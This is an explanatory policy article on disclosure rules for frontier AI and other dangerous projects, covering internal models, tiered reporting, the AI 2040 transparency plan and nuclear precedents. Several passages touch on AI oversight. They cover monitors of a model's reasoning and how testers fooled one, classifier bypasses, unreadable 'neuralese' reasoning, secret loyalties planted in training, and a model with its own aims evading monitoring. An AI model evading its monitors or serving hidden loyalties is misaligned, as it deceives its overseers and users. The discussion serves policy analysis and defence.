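# Disclosure requirements for dangerous technology projects and the risk of hidden projects

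## What disclosure duties are and what counts as a hidden project

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell someone outside a project what its staff are doing and how they handle the risks. Governments impose such duties on chemical plants, drug trials, nuclear facilities and, more recently, companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The duties matter most for high-danger projects, meaning research or development programmes whose failure, theft or misuse could kill or harm very many people. Supporters expect outsiders to catch mistakes that insiders miss or avoid looking for. Critics reply that disclosure can give dangerous knowledge to people who will use it, and that the people running the worst projects will hide them.

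### The gap between internal and released AI models

AI companies hold models that are ahead of anything the public can use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Delaney and Acharya, reported that in August 2025 OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but also had an unreleased model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school pupils. The public would wait months for that model. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* gave its score as 35 out of 42, in a test that OpenAI ran itself with three former medallists as graders. OpenAI did not disclose how the model's design differed from its predecessors or what each solution cost.

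Delaney and Acharya give two main reasons why a developer keeps a model in-house. One is safety testing, which they welcome. The other is competition, because a model that can do the work of engineers and AI researchers speeds up its owner, and selling access would speed up the owner's rivals too. They warned that the gap between in-house and public models could widen and that some important systems might never reach the public. Events since then support their claim about the value of in-house use better than their forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the estimated success rate of its AI agents on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, so in-house use clearly has some value. Yet OpenAI has also kept selling new models, releasing a flagship in September (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) and another in November (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2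 Astra and Sol*).

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model", meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, so they do not represent 722 separate solved problems, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing cost, but left out the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its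 unreleased model* reported that an independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. The panel also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use.

Outsiders learned a good deal from this about what the model can prove, at a time OpenAI chose, but they can infer very little about what it could do for someone planning a cyberattack. OpenAI writes that it is working to release the model responsibly. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public, though the article mostly retold October's events.

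Evidence on the usual length of the gap is patchy. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not state how long they had access. Some evidence comes from accidents, as when a US government staff member leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, another developer, in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

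An internal model is one that its developer uses in-house, whether or not customers can use it too. Earlier writers reserved the term for models that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for the broader definition because a model that writes training code or generates training data for its successors poses much the same risks in that role whether or not it is also on sale. They call the narrower group "unreleased models" and acknowledge that these pose a separate problem, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what a thief could do with them.

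### What makes a project high-danger

A project can cause harm without selling anything, whether through an accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, through theft, or through misuse by people with authorized access. Delaney and Acharya point out that nobody exempts a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens from scrutiny just because it has no product on the market, and they see no reason to treat an AI model in testing differently.

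Disclosure duties are harder to define for AI than for pathogen research. A laboratory usually knows which pathogens it holds, and a regulator can list the dangerous ones. An AI developer learns much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. A duty that starts before training therefore needs a proxy for danger, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it tracks capability only roughly. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computation when a model is used can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

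Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. AI Frontiers estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion. Delaney and Acharya add that a thief who wants a frontier model, rather than one a few months behind, has to steal an internal model. They cite a security scale from the research institute RAND that runs from level 1, enough to deter hobby hackers, to level 5, secure against the most capable attackers in the world. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, Google claimed alignment with level 2.

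### Who receives the information, and when

A project can disclose information to the public, approved outsiders, a regulator, or a rival state. Public disclosure means publishing information for anyone to read. Vetted access gives approved outside researchers or auditors fuller information, subject to conditions. Regulator-only reporting gives information to an authority that keeps it from the public. Arms-control treaties have obliged governments to declare weapons to rival states, which also read whatever a project publishes.

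The value of vetted access depends on its conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR also saw the models' unedited written reasoning and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored them. This is far more than the public gets, but METR had access only by invitation. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own non-public information and could leave silently at any point before they approved its release. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped these terms, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide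 robust accountability".

The timing of a duty matters as much as its audience. If disclosure is required before work starts, an authority can still refuse or change the plan, as a drug regulator can before the first patient takes a dose, but there are no results to report yet. Disclosure before release suits products but can miss work that is kept internal. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

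Requiring reports while work is under way closes some of that gap, but the rules must then settle when a report is due. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers keep retraining and redeploying internal systems, so there is no natural date for a report. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reporting after each important change is more informative but lets the developer decide what counts as important. Charnock and colleagues propose combining the two, with a report due after any significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A duty to report after an incident has the advantage of covering events that have already happened, and it is mostly useful for preventing the next incident.

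### Four kinds of hidden project

The term "hidden project" covers two situations that people often confuse. An undisclosed project is lawful work that the public does not know about. An undeclared project is work concealed from an authority that has a legal right to know about it. In practice, hidden work comes in four kinds, and a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

Much hidden work is lawful but unannounced. OpenAI's mathematics model was unannounced until September 2026, when the company first published a result from it. A law requiring regular reports on internal use could have covered the model before then, but a law requiring a safety report at release would not have, because there was no release.

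Other work falls just below a legal threshold. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer stopped training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 90% of the threshold, its model would fall outside the definition. The developer could then improve the model's answers by using more computation for each one. Regular reports on internal use would miss this model if the duty to report used the same threshold. A rule based on tested abilities could cover it if someone ran the tests.

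Classified programmes, which a state keeps secret by law, are usually exempt from ordinary disclosure duties. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and all but a few members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing its purpose. Even a law that required every company to publish its most dangerous research, with no threshold, would not cover such a programme if the law included the usual exemption for state secrets. Oversight of these programmes has to come from inside the government, through legislators or inspectors with security clearance, or from a treaty.

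Other projects are concealed illegally. The Soviet Union ran a large germ-weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The ban covered all of this work, with no threshold or exemption that excluded it, but the convention had no inspectors. The programme was also classified under Soviet law, so a project can be a lawful state secret in its own country and still breach a treaty. An inspectorate with the power to search for banned weapons would have no authority over an unannounced AI model that breaks no law.

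### Declaration, verification and information hazards

A declaration is a project's or a state's own statement of what it is doing. Verification means checking that statement without relying on the word of whoever made it. Charnock and colleagues concede that most reports on internal models would be declarations, because an outsider without access to the models and the systems around them can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to show. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That argument assumes that the truth eventually comes out, which is in doubt when no outsider can enter the project.

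The mathematics papers are an unusually concrete example of the distinction. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its model. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had such a check. Three papers from the full set were taken down within two days, after experts found a significant error.

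A computer can verify a proof without verifying the argument in the published paper. OpenAI had also issued a Lean version of its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two. For another result, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, outsiders have only OpenAI's announcement of 26 October. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

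Inspectors of reactors or AI models have to establish that the object in front of them is the one declared and that the declaration leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors call these tests correctness and completeness. A hidden project means the declaration is incomplete. Checking declared sites will not by itself reveal such a project, so inspectors also need other methods, such as searching for undeclared data centres.

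Verification and publication can both create information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a detailed account of the monitoring around an AI model, which could show an attacker, or a model with aims of its own, how to evade that monitoring. A description of how the developer trains the model to behave well will generally reveal no such weakness. They also warn that news of a company moving its computing power towards internal AI research could push competitors to do the same. Trade secrets differ from information hazards because their release costs the owner money but need not endanger anyone. However, a company that wants to keep a trade secret has an obvious reason to describe it as a hazard.

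### Four views on disclosure

Advocates of full openness believe that dangerous work is safest when anyone can examine it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this view and proposes making nearly all frontier AI research public while keeping model weights secure. Advocates of tiered disclosure want a public summary, with fuller detail for regulators and vetted researchers. Defenders of secrecy think that the knowledge itself is the main danger and that as few people as possible should have it. Others put inspection first because they think a declaration is useful only to the extent that outsiders can check it.

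They disagree partly about facts. One question is whether published research helps attackers more than it helps the people looking for errors, and the answer may differ between a virus and an AI model. Another is whether auditors and regulators with private access stay independent of the companies that grant it. A new disclosure duty could reveal projects, or it could lead their owners to keep them below the reporting threshold, have them classified, or move them to another country. Every view except the one favoring secrecy depends to some degree on whether anyone can find undeclared projects.

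## The case for opening dangerous research to everyone

### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear technology before the first atomic bomb exploded. After he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, the British government told him about the secret joint American-British bomb project. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) published memoranda he had written for American leaders since 1944 and called for an "open world", in which social conditions and technical enterprises in every country, including military preparations, would be common knowledge.

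Bohr wrote that various countries had explored atomic energy in secret because they feared falling behind. In July 1944 he told President Roosevelt that preventing such a contest would take openness about industry and military plans, and that governments were unlikely to agree to this without a guarantee of common security. In his memorandum of March 1945, he wrote that everyone would need full information about scientific discoveries and that governments would have to accept international control of all large technical projects, both civilian and military. He thought such control was practical because making the explosive material takes a distinctive industrial effort, which inspectors could supervise if they had a guaranteed right to do so.

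By 1948 the United Nations talks on atomic energy had failed to produce an agreement. Bohr concluded that governments would not agree on controls until they trusted one another, and that trust required information. He urged the United States to offer mutual openness, since the countries that had pioneered the technology had valuable information to share. He expected the offer to do good even if others turned it down, because a government that refused would in effect admit that it doubted its own cause. He declined to join the 1950 Stockholm Appeal to abolish nuclear weapons. According to Finn Aaserud's account in NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr insisted that a full exchange of information had to come first.

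Bohr admitted that his plan might look utopian and that it would demand more of countries building a new social order in "temporary seclusion", which presumably meant the Soviet Union. His letter first appeared in Russian 35 years later, according to *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985). In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's chief technical adviser on arms control, with starting several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. Von Hippel believes these initiatives helped to end the nuclear arms race. If he is right, the episode supports Bohr's claim that openness builds confidence. But Gorbachev's government already wanted arms control, so the episode is weak evidence that an American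 offer would have persuaded Stalin's government in 1950.

### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

Later proposals extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) proposed a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with room to add other technologies. A body of experts would regulate work that could cause a global catastrophe. If the evidence gave reasonable grounds for concern, states would have to impose safeguards, and the technology's proponents could then try to rebut the concern.

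Wilson wanted the public involved partly because scientists who assess their own work face pressure to make profits, achieve breakthroughs and beat rival groups. He pointed to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose scientists assessed the safety of their own particle collider. He also thought the public should have a say in how much risk is acceptable. His treaty would give civil society seats on the expert body and create a public forum on which technologies to develop. The experts would have to invite and consider public comments before any major decision that was not urgent. States and companies would have to report on their work, and the public would receive at least an annual report on safety and a summary of current legal obligations.

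Wilson favors public participation in decisions about dangerous research but tiered disclosure of the research itself. Under his proposal, laboratories above a threshold of danger would register, give notice of certain regulated activities, and open their records to international inspectors rather than to the public. An international body would also review dangerous publications and make scientists redact sensitive details. His examples were a bird flu virus that scientists engineered in 2011 to spread between ferrets, and the US government's release of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

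### How total research transparency would work

The AI Futures Project goes further than Wilson, although only for AI. It proposes total research transparency as part of a scenario, *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The project describes this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that the deal's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

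The project set three conditions for any transparency scheme. Each government must be able to check how the other uses its computing power without relying on trust, model weights must be safe from theft by states, and ordinary customers must keep access to frontier models.

To meet these conditions, the plan separates the data centres that run models from those that develop them. Inference data centres serve customers and run only approved models. A customer can send any request, but only verified model output can leave, so the weights stay inside. All training and experiments happen in research and development (R&D) data centres. These are grouped on campuses, where technology companies still own and operate their facilities. US and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, make sure that each company logs its activities.

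Information from the R&D data centres goes into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the model weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), some training data and some training settings. Nobody may view it directly, including the company's own staff.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people inside the security boundary can read it directly.
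- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the R&D data centre, including what researchers do on its machines, and anyone can read it.

Anyone may request material from the transparent internal database, and whatever leaves the campus also enters the public record. A cap limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, and people bid for that capacity in a continuous auction. Algorithms take little space to describe, so the project expects almost all of them to become public immediately.

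Members of the public could also buy computing time in the R&D data centres and have the same access as the companies' researchers. They could run experiments on a partly trained model, monitor training, or ask an AI to search the internal database and write a report.

The cap exists mainly to protect the weights, which are very large. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that smuggling them out over the network would take decades. That depends on how much of the connection a thief can use. At one megabyte a second, a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take under 12 days to transfer. A thief who could use only 1% of the capacity without attracting attention would need about three years, or about 30 years for a model ten times larger. The cap therefore works only if the auditors notice unusual traffic. It also cannot apply to the much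 faster connection that carries finished weights to the inference data centres.

The project compared this design with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary, and the public sees only reports that both governments have approved and possibly redacted. Researchers can go home, taking what they remember with them. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. The third alternative is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could enforce this ban without seeing any algorithms.

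| Design | Who can examine the research | New training runs | Project's guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside; the public reads approved reports | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave | Yes | 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody, because there is no such research | No | No estimate |

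### Arguments for letting everyone see the research

The project's main argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to develop or use. At present, a small group of officials would have to judge them, and the only experts with up-to-date information would be employees of the regulated companies. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, because a competitor has a reason to point out recklessness. But all the companies have a reason to resist industry-wide regulation, and if the government brought in outside experts, it might choose the wrong ones. If the evidence were public, anyone could find and explain mistakes, and judges could see whether a regulator was acting reasonably. Many more researchers could also work on making AI systems safe, since most of those with the skills had no access to the latest models in 2026.

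Computer security offers a partial precedent. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how security researchers gradually developed norms for balancing openness against its side effects, and looks for lessons that apply to AI. The comparison works well for a flaw in a safety case, which a company can fix once someone points it out, but less well for a new training method, which nobody can withdraw after publishing it.

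On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member adds the practical argument that outsiders often don't know in advance which information will matter. The argument draws on the pilot in which four companies let METR assess their internal models. METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw the evidence, and justify each question by an obvious link to that argument. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form humans cannot read (all four companies answered that they did not use such designs), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

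Confidentiality was also a problem because, for months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, those peers raised considerations it had missed. This account comes from one insider, but better auditors would not fix this weakness of vetted access, because even a very good auditor can fail to ask about a risk that nobody has thought of yet.

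The next argument is that openness would reduce the reward for racing. The project believes that a company's main advantage over its competitors is its algorithms, and a company that had to publish them would gain little by finding better ones first. The project's example is "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, but each company has an incentive to study neuralese in case a competitor does. Under total research transparency, everyone would see a serious attempt and could copy the result, so companies would have little reason to try.

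It is less clear that openness would slow the field as a whole. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Google published the transformer, the model design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses. Publishing a discovery can weaken the incentive to make the next one while giving every competitor a better starting point. The project also proposes that both governments regulate the pace of algorithmic progress directly, and it treats the change in incentives as a second layer of defence.

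Openness would also make it harder to break the rules inside a declared data centre. A company planning a forbidden training run might fool a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict every analysis that the public would run on its logs. The METR author adds that regulators would not have to define every edge case in advance, because researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to call out a rival that followed the letter of a rule but ignored its purpose. However, this openness would not reveal undeclared data centres.

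Finally, the project claims that openness would prevent secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve its developer or a government against the interests of its users. US and Chinese monitors would track every step of training and publish the record, so anyone could trace where a model's behaviour came from. It argues that this would all but eliminate the threat unless the two governments colluded. That seems too confident, because a developer can shape a model's loyalties through its training data, and some of that data would be in the database that nobody may read. Outsiders could still test the finished model for signs of bias, but a well-hidden loyalty might appear only in rare situations.

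### Leaks to covert projects

The project accepts that total research transparency, the design it favors, would help covert projects. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this design, compared with 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these estimates very rough and says that its members are not security experts. It still recommends total research transparency because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

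The comparison with filtered transparency gives this judgement some support. Under filtered transparency, nearly half of the progress would leak anyway, because researchers who leave the site can remember a good algorithm. Opening everything would raise that share by 20 percentage points and let the whole world check the safety cases. The choice between total research transparency and algorithmic security is harder, because total transparency would leak almost five times as much. But algorithmic security also has a large drawback, since the outside world would have to trust auditors who could report very little. The project also doubts that anyone can protect algorithms against the most capable states.

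The percentages leave out timing. An algorithm that leaks after three years is worth much less to a covert project than one the project can read the day it is discovered. Total research transparency would publish most algorithms immediately, while a researcher under filtered transparency might pass them on late or incompletely. So the difference between the two designs is probably larger than the 20 points suggest.

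The judgement also depends on how much a covert effort could do with a good algorithm. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects such an effort to be short of computing power, with only about 1.5% of existing chips escaping the search. Its plan would also steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, so that there would be fewer dangerous ideas to leak. The reader who raised the transformer example replied that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would rather make it a crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack security clearance. Another reader answered that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source for the figure. A third noted that under a secrecy regime run jointly by the US and China, either government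 could use such an algorithm without telling the other.

The scenario includes a difficult case, in which a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice, and regulators then argue about a ban. The scenario concedes that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two governments eventually ban this type of work, but only after the early results are public.

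The project's judgement is reasonable if dangerous AI continues to need huge amounts of computing power, because most of the danger would then be in declared data centres, where public criticism can help. It would be wrong if a small covert group could turn a published idea into a dangerous system. The argument also applies poorly to engineered viruses, because the published method may be much of what an attacker lacks.

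### Objections to the plan

The project acknowledges the drawback of "safety theatre", in which a company that cannot keep its results private may avoid research that would embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour in its own models. Filtered transparency would discourage such work less, because only auditors and other companies would see the results. The public's right to run experiments would partly remedy the problem, since outsiders could run the tests that a company avoided. But they would have to pay for the computing time, and they would know less than the company about where to look.

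A more basic objection is that disclosure doesn't settle what to do about the information. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a published critique, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI systems but finds no procedure in the plan for deciding what to ban. In the 2031 example, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. A reply on behalf of the team behind the plan says that they considered a more detailed structure, would welcome a better one, and still think that well-informed bargaining improves on the present situation. That may be true, but the critic also argues that governments will hesitate to sign a deal when they don't know how it would resolve disputes.

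Séb Krier, another critic, complained that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to allow. The project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that US and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research, and that the evidence behind each ban would be public. Publishing the evidence would make a bad ban easier to challenge, although the regulators would still decide.

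According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the wider plan would also expose ordinary users to government surveillance, because monitors would have physical access to almost everything that people ask AI systems to do. The plan would guarantee that providers keep no record of consumer queries, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity worldwide, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It would allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents, about a million times as much, without that guarantee. The plan's proponents reply that it would still work if the guarantee covered a far larger share of capacity. They also expect government surveillance to be worse under most other plans, because fewer companies would control frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. The critic still worries that governments could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules.

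The deal could also collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Tom Davidson, whose criticism appears in *Additional research for Plan A*, warns that the plan would leave the world with a lot of extra computing power, which companies could quickly switch to dangerous research if regulation failed. Openness would increase this danger in one respect, because every company would already have its competitors' algorithms. The supplement suggests limiting the supply of computing power instead of holding back algorithms, because this would leave less capacity to redirect and might be easier to enforce.

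Political resistance is the most immediate obstacle. The project expects opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch, since its plan would give away valuable intellectual property and help a geopolitical rival. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want the deal either. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other industries, so Beijing may not believe it needs an intrusive agreement to avoid defeat. The reply is that the United States will have more reason to want a deal if China catches up, which is plausible, but both governments have to want one at the same time.

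Supporters hope a crisis will change the politics. Alexander argues that the plan should be published now because governments in a crisis turn to whatever proposal is ready. The METR author on Planned Obsolescence is enthusiastic about total research transparency but expects the world to settle for independent auditors who examine the companies on the public's behalf.

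## The case for public summaries with fuller access for regulators and vetted researchers

Under tiered disclosure, independent auditors and regulators see sensitive details that the public does not. Supporters hope to gain most of the benefit of outside scrutiny without handing new methods to competitors or attackers. Success depends largely on who decides what is sensitive and how freely the auditors and regulators can inspect a project.

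### Proposals for dividing the information

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed an early scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Only governments would learn how a developer builds and uses its models, including details of current and planned training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive test results, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards. An accident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design and training data. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive anyone else's.

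The general public is not among the recipients, so it would have to rely on whatever developers chose to publish. The scheme also assumes that someone can separate facts about how a model works from facts about its safety, which Kolt and colleagues concede is difficult. For example, a new way of training a model to follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so competitors would want to know about it.

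Companies may hesitate to report problems that could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose removing the company's name from some reports sent to competitors and experts, while giving governments the full version. They admit that readers might guess the company from the tests it ran. The law could also shield companies from liability for what they report and punish deliberate or negligent misreporting.

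Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, gave the public a much larger role in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but both supported four measures. Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model under development, without explaining how they had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would publish their safety cases too, which they could redact to protect intellectual property and which no regulator would have to approve. Finally, the law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks.

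Public summaries with fuller access for regulators and vetted researchers would reveal far less than the total research transparency that Kokotajlo's group recommended in 2026, but they need no treaty, and companies could begin voluntarily. This approach would also have covered unreleased models from the start.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a narrower legal duty for the largest developers. The company mentioned annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year, as possible thresholds. Each developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and certify that it follows the framework. It would also publish a system card summarizing a model's tests, results and safeguards. Developers could redact sensitive information from both.

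Anthropic's proposal tied the system card to deployment, so a model that stayed in-house might never get one. It also included no outside auditor. Its main check was a ban on lying about compliance, which would give employees a clear violation to report under existing whistleblower laws.

### What developers should disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues work out what tiered disclosure would mean for internal models. Their broad definition of an internal model is based on "privileged tasks", work that shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, including testing other models and doing safety research. They list questions in four categories and suggest how to limit the harm from answering them.

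In the first category, capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its released ones, where they are well ahead, and how they score on a few public tests of AI research skills. It would also report how much of the in-house computing it uses to run models goes to internal ones, as a share of the total. The answers could reveal a new training run or a change of strategy to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would have developers give details of a model's origins to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. Developers could publish computing figures in summarized form, or share them only with regulators and with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

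Questions about usage cover the tasks a model performs, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer that answers them risks exposing valuable working methods and attracting criticism for giving its models too much freedom. The remedy is to publish a general description and share the details of each process only with trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but argue that a developer benefits from finding a dangerous practice early. That seems true over the long run, though a company in a close race may care more about the next few months.

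For safety mitigations, a developer would describe how it monitors its models, how it has tried to defeat that monitoring, and how the models score on tests for misbehaviour. Some of this would help an attacker, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to share sensitive documents through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries, while the public reads a redacted account. They have some evidence that such sharing is useful. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

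Governance covers forbidden uses, staff access, reporting channels and the company's response to worrying behaviour. A company with weak procedures might avoid examining them closely if it had to publish the results. It might also point to a competitor with weaker procedures as a reason not to improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews with a public summary. Confidentiality could make companies more candid, but it also removes some of the public pressure to fix problems.

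If a developer will not answer everything, they would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does it monitor, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures protect its internal use of AI?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in a system card, because the chapter would appear only when a company releases a new product. Companies could publish a full report after a major jump in capability and a short update when little has changed. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the beginning, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. They also worry that companies will treat the list as the most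 they need to disclose.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 March a developer starts using an unreleased model to write training code and run experiments. The model works for up to two days without human direction, and experts review 40% of its changes to the training code. It uses 60% of the computing power the company uses to run models in-house. It is also far better than the company's released models at finding software flaws. A second AI model monitors the first model's written reasoning. In 20 attempts, the company's testers fooled the monitor three times.

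Charnock and colleagues leave open exactly who should see what, but their remedies suggest a division like this:

| Category | Public | Vetted researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | An internal model is far ahead of released models at finding software flaws | Full test results, the model's origins, and access to run new tests | The same results and origins, plus the 60% share of computing power |
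| Usage | The model writes training code, and experts review 40% of its changes | The two-day working periods, details of each process, and samples of unreviewed changes | The same details, plus the defects that reviewers found |
| Safety mitigations | A second model monitors the first, and the company has tested the monitor | The monitor's design and the three successful attempts to fool it | The same test results and the company's plan to fix the weaknesses |
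| Governance | Forbidden uses and the planned response to worrying behaviour | Internal policies, past incidents and interviews with staff | Who has access, all incident reports and the results of internal audits |

The regulator and the vetted researcher would receive their first reports when the company began using the model on 1 March. The company could release the public summary at the same time and add the model's origins after a short delay. If nothing important changed, the next report would be due by 30 May, 90 days later. But if on 10 April the company began using the model to generate training data for its successor, it would have to report that immediately, even if it believed its existing safety case covered the new task.

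The public summary would reveal that a model with unusual hacking ability was changing the company's training code and that nobody checked most of the changes, which would be useful to journalists and legislators. It would not show whether the monitor works, and publishing the three successful attempts to beat the monitor would teach other people how to do it. A vetted researcher could repeat those attempts and try new ones. The regulator could track the 60% figure over time, since a rising share may indicate that the company is automating its research. The public version should leave that figure out because it would also interest competitors.

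### Access as a legal right

In the worked example, the vetted researcher needs the company's cooperation, but European law offers a way to make such access a right. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, lets researchers seek non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern the risks these services pose to society or the measures companies take against those risks.

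Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision and sends the company a formal request.

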